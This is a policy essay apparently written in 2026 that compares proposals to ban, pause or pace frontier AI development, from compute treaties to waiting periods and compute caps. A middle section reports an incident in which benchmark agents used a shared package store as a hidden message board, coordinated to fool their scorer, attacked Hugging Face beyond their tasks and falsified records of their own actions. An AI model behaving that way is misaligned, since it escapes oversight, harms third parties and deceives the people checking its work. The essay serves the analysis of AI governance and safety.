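Automated research falls somewhere in between, because benchmarks like TasteVal can measure parts of it but its overall effect on a company is much harder to establish. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's earlier attempt, published in February, for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Current models already do much of this work. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, though people still mostly choose which problems to work on.

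### Keeping the precursor list narrow

People who prefer a ban to a pause usually do so because a ban is narrow, but adding a list of precursors gives up much of that advantage. Hacking, like automated research, draws on ordinary programming skills. ControlAI's bill reflects this overlap: it would also require developers to manage other abilities likely to "produce transferable gains" in a listed skill. Read literally, the bill might require developers to limit how well their models write software.

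The ban on automated research could also stop safety work. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The bill would probably make it a crime in Britain to have agents do this, even though many people hope to use a pause for this kind of research.

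IFP, a Washington think tank, finds good evidence that companies are moving quickly toward fully automated AI research, but thinks the resulting speed-up and risks are less well understood. It also worries that a political backlash could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans.

Supporters can reply that a ban with no safety margin is narrow only because it acts too late, and that any margin will catch some harmless systems. ControlAI's proposal also includes some protection against overly broad rules. Before prescribing precautions on skills, ministers would have to show Parliament evidence that the rules go no further than the threat requires. They would have to review that evidence at least every six months, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk.

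The reply justifies some breadth, but it doesn't justify a rule like the precursor clause of the Sanders and Casar bill, which applies as soon as a model shows any trace of a listed ability. A workable list would set a level for each ability, above what ordinary assistants can do and far enough below the dangerous level to leave the calculated margin. If present models already exceed that level, as they may in hacking, the drafter has to decide openly whether to withdraw them or accept a smaller margin.

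Restricting fewer precursors also helps. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban only self-improving AI, and only until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). If the law can restrict just one precursor, automated research is probably the best choice, because it affects how fast all the others grow. But the law's definition of automated research has to distinguish a researcher using a coding assistant from an AI that runs the research itself.

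ControlAI's bill draws that line at human approval. Automated research would be legal if a person specifies or approves the objectives, designs and methods before each major stage. This would protect most ordinary use of AI tools, and Anthropic could have run its supervision project legally by having someone approve the experiments. It also leaves a loophole, since an employee could approve hundreds of plans a day without reading them. The bill's clause on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on automated research lacks this wording and should include it.

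## Whether to halt frontier training well before superintelligence

A large enough safety margin would mean halting frontier training now. Some writers want this, while others think a halt today would use up time that people will need more later.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign the 2023 pause letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month halt would be better than none, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The field had taken more than 60 years to reach GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long.

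Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that fell as methods improved. He considered exempting models trained only on biology, unless the exemption complicated matters. He also wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data center, even one belonging to a nuclear power, and later had to explain that he was not proposing nuclear first strikes.

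Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which puts numbers on their position:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, as would post-training above 10²³ FLOP.
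- Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse or halt them.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- Governments would also restrict some research on AI methods.

The treaty's ceiling on training compute is about a hundredth of what the largest runs so far have used, so the treaty would end frontier training rather than freeze it at its current level. A cluster of 16 H100s running at full speed would take two years to reach the ceiling.

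The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, rather than by comparing its performance on cognitive tasks with that of people. Nobody could safely test a finished system for that ability. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to prove what an unfinished system was going to become.

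### Why not wait for a clearer sign

Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. METR and Anthropic had trouble deciding whether Anthropic's models had crossed a much lower threshold, which suggests he was right. *Stop AI Now* argues that a breakthrough in long-term memory or efficiency could suddenly turn a useful assistant that needs a lot of help into a system nobody is sure how to stop. It also argues that the focus on obvious dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, has drawn attention away from unknown ones.

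Small risks also add up. If each new generation of models had a 3 percent chance of crossing the line into superintelligence unnoticed, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations would be about 26 percent.

This is a good argument for stopping somewhere, but not for setting the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP in particular. Companies have already trained models with a hundred times as much compute, and none of those models is superintelligent, so a halt at the present level would avoid the unknown just as well, at least at first. The lower ceiling makes more sense as an allowance for better methods. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs in about four and a half years.

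The case for stopping also depends on how much anyone can trust current alignment methods. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky expects the first failure with a superintelligence to kill the people who would have learned from it. Others are much less certain. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 essay, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and on roughly the current path. That range is too wide to settle much, but even its low end is a far higher risk of disaster than regulators would accept for an airliner.

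### The Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of an early halt can also point to what existing models have done. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Within days, hundreds of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published its findings on August 26, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

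Some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they shared a store of software packages with other agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they used the store as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were mostly looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

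About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognized that joining was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions to get past a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

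These figures are approximate, because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The main facts are serious even if the figures are imprecise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that the models OpenAI was training had access to a shared message board for months, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack.

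The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score rather than gain power, so the incident is weak evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone. It is much stronger evidence that a leading developer can lose track of a large group of agents. A halt on training also does not restrict models that already exist. OpenAI had already trained these models, so a ban on new training that began in July would not have prevented the attack. Preventing another attack requires rules on how companies contain and monitor the models they use internally.

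In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one. A group of agents slightly better at hiding might have left nothing for OpenAI to find.

### Carlsmith on when restraint helps

Joe Carlsmith's March 2026 essay is probably the most careful attempt to say when restraining AI development is worth it. Carlsmith thinks safety depends on how fast people learn to make AI safe, how well they can measure the danger, and whether they can restrain development when the danger is too high. He wants governments to build the ability to restrain development now, and to use it if the evidence shows that they have to. He says that critics who admit restraint might be necessary for survival, but oppose it anyway, have a plan "to die" in those cases.

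A delay has to reduce the risk from AI faster than other risks build up, and it also has to hold back the people most likely to ignore it. At the recent rate of improvement in methods, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Governments can find data centers fairly easily, but research is much harder to monitor, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to stop all of it frightening. He therefore thinks an international halt could work for at least a few years, but doubts it could last for decades. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

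A halt should also include a way to restart. Carlsmith calls stopping progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting". Within one country, a regulator can do both without building any AI, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without making them. An international body would find this harder, because inspectors who judged a country's safety case would see secrets that could help a rival's hidden project.

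Carlsmith thinks restraint does harm if it puts control of AI in too few hands, for instance by merging all development into one project or by relying on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules. It could also let authoritarian states catch up, or cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. If AI makes biological weapons steadily easier to produce, a pause that begins later will hold the world at a more dangerous level. He counts this as a reason to pause earlier if anyone is going to pause at all.

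He also questions whether rivals are bound to race. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your side builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other side does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other side is certain to race, you have good reason to race too. But if it holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so holding back is better for you as well.

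The example can be taken a step further. If you stop, and the other side also stops with probability *q*, the chance of extinction is

10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 50*q* percent

This is below 50 percent whenever *q* is above 0.2. So if extinction is all that matters, stopping first is worthwhile even if the other side has only a 21 percent chance of following. The numbers are invented, and someone who also cares who wins would want that chance to be higher. A rival who thinks the danger is imaginary may never follow.

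Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, believes the danger is now great enough to justify stopping even if others do not. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that it is not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory, and that each person or laboratory that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but said he was a lot less confident than two weeks before. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but rejects the view, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, that people should give up on technical alignment research in the meantime.

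### The case for waiting

The main argument for delaying a halt is that safety researchers learn most from the strongest models. *AI pause will likely backfire* treats the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers had no general system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran occasional toy experiments, with poor results. The essay concludes that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable.

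That history is good evidence that researchers need a capable general model, but it doesn't show that they need one stronger than today's. Researchers in 2020 could not have asked AI agents to design and run alignment experiments, as Anthropic did in 2026. A halt on new models that left existing ones available for this work would hinder alignment research much less than the same halt would have in 2020.

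Timing also matters because Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research during a slowdown. If they will soon be able to do five years of human research in one, a one-year pause before that point would produce a fifth as much safety work as the same pause afterward. If voters and companies will tolerate only one pause, using it too early would be a mistake. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pauses don't maximize the time spent at the capability levels that matter most. He would instead limit the compute used for AI research and tax the deployment of models above a certain capability.

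Because Carlsmith's rules would apply again at each new level of capability, nobody would have to save a pause for the right moment. No country has such rules yet, so the objection that a pause should be saved is still serious. But the right moment may be close, since the best models already choose some research experiments more efficiently than human experts do.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to act later. They argue that some policies reduce risk without slowing innovation much. Governments should build this capacity whichever side is right about timing, since a halt also needs officials who understand AI. But building capacity will not be enough if dangerous systems arrive before the government is ready.

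Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the discussion is premature. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that it made no sense to regulate research over existential risk before anyone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He has also compared such rules to regulating jet airliners in the 1920s, before jet engines existed. On this view, engineers make a technology safe as they develop it, and they can't do that for a machine nobody knows how to build.

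LeCun's standard is a poor guide to danger in 2026. AI models still need far more experience than a cat to learn about the physical world, but they can prove open mathematical conjectures and organize a break-in. He could still be right that current methods will never lead to superintelligence. If so, a halt would give up useful models without preventing a catastrophe, though it might prevent more incidents like the one in July.

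### Pausing now in order to negotiate

The AI Futures Project wants an early halt for different reasons. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

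Diplomats don't need stronger models to do their work, which partly answers the objection that a pause should come later. But if talks fail, the United States will have given up part of its lead for nothing.

Lifland is replying to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

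People who want to stop now also doubt that a better political moment will come. The commentary on the draft treaty rejects smaller steps that would only keep a shutdown possible, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms people's lives.

Events after the July break-in give each side some support, because the incident increased the pressure to stop, but not yet by enough to bring about an extended pause. Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause, quoting their past promises to stop if safeguards fell behind. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI was deliberately slowing development and had locked down a model that reached its "critical" threshold, but it had no interest in an extended pause.

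Campaigning too early could also backfire. In the exchange over *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Anton Leicht worries that people concerned about extinction may have enough influence to damage their cause, but too little to steer a broader movement toward a costly policy such as an international pause.

The proposals differ in what they would stop as well as when.

| Proposal | What would stop | When | What could restart it |
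|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky in TIME** | Large training runs and large chip clusters | At once | No stated condition |
| **Draft treaty** | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research; large clusters move to monitored sites | When the treaty takes effect | The agency can change the limits or exempt uses it considers safe |
| **Irving** | Capabilities research at frontier laboratories | At once, even alone | No stated condition |
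| **Lifland** | AI research and development | As soon as possible | Failed talks, with a slow restart; a deal would set its own terms |
| **Carlsmith** | The next stage of frontier development, but not alignment research or harmless uses | When safety requires it | A neutral body accepts a safety case |
| **Winter and Bullock** | Nothing for now | Later, if necessary | Does not apply |
| **LeCun** | Nothing | Premature to decide | Does not apply |

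Yudkowsky's plan would also end most use of existing models, because few machines outside the large clusters could run them for millions of people. A pause on research and development could leave those models available.

### The facts in dispute

Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreements about AI policy stem from different expectations about how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects slow progress sees little reason to give up better models now, while someone who expects companies to automate AI research within months may see no later opportunity to act. Better measurements would help, but current ones give widely different results.

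Another open question is whether safety lessons from one generation of models apply to the next. If evaluators' predictions about new models proved right several times in a row, the case for waiting to halt training would be much stronger. The July incident is evidence against waiting, at least until companies can show that their monitoring would catch a similar group of agents.

The most important disagreement may be over how many years alignment will take. If it takes one or two, a country with a large enough lead could pause alone, and it would make sense to wait until AI can do more of the research. If it takes ten, negotiations have to start early, because no country has a lead that long. If it takes thirty, as Yudkowsky suggested, limits on chips and training runs will not last long enough, and governments would also have to restrict research on better methods.

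## Limiting the speed of development instead of stopping it

In 2026, several heads of the companies that would have to obey a halt came out in favor of a milder option, pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier AI becomes more capable without stopping it. A pause cuts that rate to zero for a time. Pacing sets no final limit on capability, unlike a ban on superintelligence, which limits how capable AI can become without limiting the rate.

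Supporters disagree about how slow development should be. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles per hour to 10,000. Pacing of this kind would let progress continue at its old speed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants progress to be slower than it is now, and the AI Futures Project wants it to be much slower still.

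### From the employee letter to Amodei's second essay

The campaign began with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the world might need to buy time if AI took over AI research, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

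Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

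He thought the 2023 pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits, and that those governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

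Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The endorsements required little of those who gave them, since Amodei had committed only his own company to anything.

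On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
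- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check each company's precautions.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones.
- **Capability thresholds.** A model that reached certain thresholds could not go ahead "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the wording that ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes.

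States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points but objects to the premise that careful companies can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this premise more than he argues for it.

Anthropic also took steps of its own, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights from theft. It is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on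 making future models more capable. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This last step is the headline of Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a company can lose customers when a product is late even though its researchers keep finding better methods. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day.

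### Whether self-improvement is a reason to slow down

The case for pacing depends on how dangerous it would be for AI to take over AI research. Fist and Khan examined this question in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP). They found that AI was clearly improving at the programming side of research, but the evidence on its ability to choose experiments was less clear. They cite a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

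Progress may not speed up as a result, because shortages of compute or data, or diminishing returns to research, could offset the extra effort. As of August, Epoch AI's capability index showed no recent acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled is better evidence of acceleration, but it covers only one company. ABC News reports that METR's researchers credit much of the gain to AI.

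Fist and Khan think faster progress could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has defenses against them, and could leave people less able to oversee the research. Software companies can use a new model to find and patch flaws before attackers get it, but there is no similar way to protect people from an engineered virus. Faster progress could also concentrate power. Companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If models improved several times faster, the same delay would create a much larger gap in capability between the companies and the public.

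They conclude that the risks are plausible enough to prepare for, but do not yet call for a slowdown. If one becomes necessary, they would restrict only the most dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage companies to move people and chips into safety work and applied tools. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall. That is a reasonable hope for a short restriction, but less so for one lasting several years if the best new science keeps coming from the newest general models, as it did in mathematics in 2026.

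### Safety gates

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts mechanisms for pacing AI development into three kinds: input limits, which reduce the resources that go into better AI; safety gates, which stop development until a model meets a standard; and speed limits, which cap how much progress is allowed at a time. He thinks a lasting policy has to combine all three kinds in sequence, but that practical problems make most of the mechanisms almost unworkable today.

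He also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation. A government could slow development without setting any safety standard, to give institutions and defenders time to react. Only some of Amodei's law is pacing in this sense. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators may be good policy, but they slow a company down only if somebody can act on the findings.

Amodei would let the government block training, internal use or release. He wants a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but still expects contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

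In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Pacing by safety case is stricter and puts the burden of proof on the developer. As Westover (2026) describes it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a developer must convince third-party auditors before deploying a model. If the auditors are not convinced, the developer must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

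Westover's best-known objection is that this slows development too late. He compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. To make the point, he imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that relied on the box alone could still come close to building something catastrophic, and a spy could then steal the model or the recipe for it. Rival governments also could not use the box to check whether a promise to stop later is sincere, whereas a company that slows down now, despite the disadvantages, shows that it is serious.

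These are good objections to a gate before deployment, but they are weaker against a gate before training, as Amodei's would be, particularly if the standard includes protection against theft. The government could also set the gate well below the dangerous level, with the same kind of safety margin that a ban needs.

Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. He says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve, so he expects development to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". He also worries about favoritism toward particular companies and about a halt that lasts too long. A test that nobody knows how to apply can lead to too many approvals or too few, because lenient auditors would approve every model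 and strict ones would halt development indefinitely.

If only public deployment needs approval, companies will keep their strongest models to themselves, and the public may lose track of what AI can do. Keeping these models private would also widen the gap in power that worries Fist and Khan.

### A waiting period for new models

Recursive self-improvement is hard to forbid because it comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, for example. The other extreme is what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. ControlAI's bill distinguishes the two by whether a person approved each major stage. Amodei would instead bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days,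 and an agency could extend that period substantially.

During the wait, researchers could keep using older models. They would give up the difference between the newest model and one that is 60 or 90 days old, which depends on how fast models are improving. If models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months, as the TasteVal benchmark suggests, a 90-day-old model would be about half as efficient as the newest one. If it doubled every six weeks instead, the older model would be about a quarter as efficient.

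| Wait before use in AI research | Efficiency of the best permitted model, if it doubles every 3 months | If it doubles every 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** (Anthropic) | 90% of the newest model's | 81% |
| **60 days** (Amodei, lower figure) | 63% | 40% |
| **90 days** (Amodei, upper figure) | 50% | 25% |
| **6 months** (Westover) | 25% | 6% |
| **9 months** (AI Futures Project) | 13% | 2% |

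A waiting period becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, even if the regulator makes no new decision. Officials also don't have to measure how fast a company is improving, which METR found hard to do at Anthropic.

Lifland's modeling shows the same pattern. If every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

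In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is nearly speechless at the 14-day offer. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe thing to do is stop the car. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but he now thinks it is more like 85.

Amodei's rule also has a major gap, because it slows full recursive self-improvement without forbidding it. A company could wait 90 days, have the model build its successor with no human involvement, and repeat this four times a year. A drafter who wants to prevent fully automated self-improvement should also require meaningful human approval.

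The word "significantly" creates another gap. A company could give its own researchers a series of small updates, none of them significant alone. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule would cover every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. A simpler rule from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine.

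Either way, inspectors need records of which model did what, and must decide whether a job was meant to improve capabilities or safety. Embedded evaluators could check this. A fine would be a weak penalty for a breach because the company would keep the discoveries, so the law could also delay any model built with the forbidden help for at least as long as the original wait.

### Moving compute away from AI research

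The AI Futures Project's other domestic schemes mostly limit inputs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Companies could then resume training, but they would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

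A company might label ordinary research as safety research to meet the second minimum. To discourage this, auditors would make the company publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute, so its rivals would get any advance hidden there. The government would measure how capable the models were, partly with private tests, and adjust the minimums.

A later, simpler version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap research on capabilities at 15 percent of a company's compute. In its example, an unrestricted company uses 64 percent for this research and 19 percent to serve its customers. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit, and have both people and AI classify each job. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would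 count toward the cap.

They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

A cap set as a share of compute also allows more compute as the total grows. If the company's compute tripled every year, then after about 16 months 15 percent of it would be as much as the 64 percent it had started with. Westover avoids this by suggesting a fixed amount, such as 10 percent of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026.

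Leicht thinks that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition of capabilities research. Disclosure would still be useful under other rules, since a company could evade almost any of them by hiding the chips it used to break them.

The August proposal ends with a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might require that danger to stay below a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The project thought this would be ideal if done well, because a company could earn permission to move faster by using safer methods. But a 1 percent risk each month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Westover's doubts about safety cases also apply even more strongly here, because assessors would have to put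 a number on the danger.

| Mechanism | What is measured | Who checks | If a company fails or breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government approval** (Amodei) | The risk from a new model | Agencies or licensed third parties | The government blocks training, internal use or release |
| **Safety case** (as Westover describes it) | Whether the company's argument is convincing | Third-party auditors | Development halts until the company answers their concerns |
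| **Waiting period** (Amodei) | Time before a new model works on AI research | An agency sets the length; embedded evaluators could check the records | Congress would have to set the penalty |
| **Compute reallocation** (Larsen and Dean) | The share of chip time spent on capabilities | An independent auditor | Public exposure while the scheme is voluntary; a law would need penalties |
| **Risk limit** (Lifland and colleagues) | The estimated chance of catastrophe per month | Several independent risk assessors | The company has to reduce the risk, for instance by slowing down |

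### Pacing compared with a pause and a ban

Limiting the speed of development avoids some of the drawbacks of a pause. Companies can release harmless models after a delay, without waiting for a law to expire, and safety researchers can study each new generation of models. Companies also keep their staff and customers, so the industry would not have to start over.

But it may not avoid an overhang. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, companies could move chips from serving customers to research as soon as the cap ended. In their example, the company could more than quadruple its research compute almost immediately, before counting any new chips. Ending a 90-day wait would cause a much smaller jump, because researchers would gain only models a few months better than the ones they already had. This is a good reason to prefer the waiting period if the restriction may collapse without warning, even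 though a waiting period slows progress less.

Speed limits also avoid a serious fault of banning only superintelligence, which gives companies a threshold to race toward. But they don't set a point at which development must stop. If making superintelligence safe takes ten years and pacing adds one, developers will still build it too early. Lifland similarly criticizes Amodei for saying little about international coordination, because the long slowdown Lifland thinks necessary would far outlast the US lead over China.

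Preventing a premature superintelligence therefore requires a gate or a ban in addition to pacing, and pacing would make either one easier to enforce. If officials need six months to act, an ability that doubles every three months will quadruple in that time, so the law must set its limit at a quarter of the dangerous level. If pacing stretched the doubling time to six months, the limit could be half the dangerous level.

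## Enforcing a ban with limits on computing power

Safety gates and bans on superintelligence both depend on capability tests, which are slow and easy to dispute. Inspectors can count chips much more reliably than they can test capability. People who want to enforce a ban therefore tend to turn it into limits on computing power, and the resulting law stops much the same work as a pause on training.

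The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It closely resembles the treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### From a forbidden result to limits that inspectors can count

Each country agrees in the first article not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Since nobody knows when further progress would produce it, each country also agrees to prevent activities that "materially advance toward" it. Later articles set numerical limits on these activities. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China.

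| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model** | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| **Training a new model** | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and estimated FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| **Training a new model** | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the agency grants an exemption |
| **Further training of an existing model** | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
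| **Keeping AI chips together** | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They call their compute limits best guesses. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was already slightly below the level of near-frontier models in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what already existed, and required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The draft agreement is less strict because it would let people keep using existing models.

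To a developer, this would feel like a pause, because the company could run its current models but not train a bigger one. The main differences from a pause are that the agreement has no end date and restricts research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to use them.

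### Why the limit is sixteen chips

A ceiling on training would be worthless if developers could exceed it on chips that nobody watches. The limit on unmonitored clusters is supposed to make that too slow to be worth trying. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed during training, a run at the ceiling takes

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

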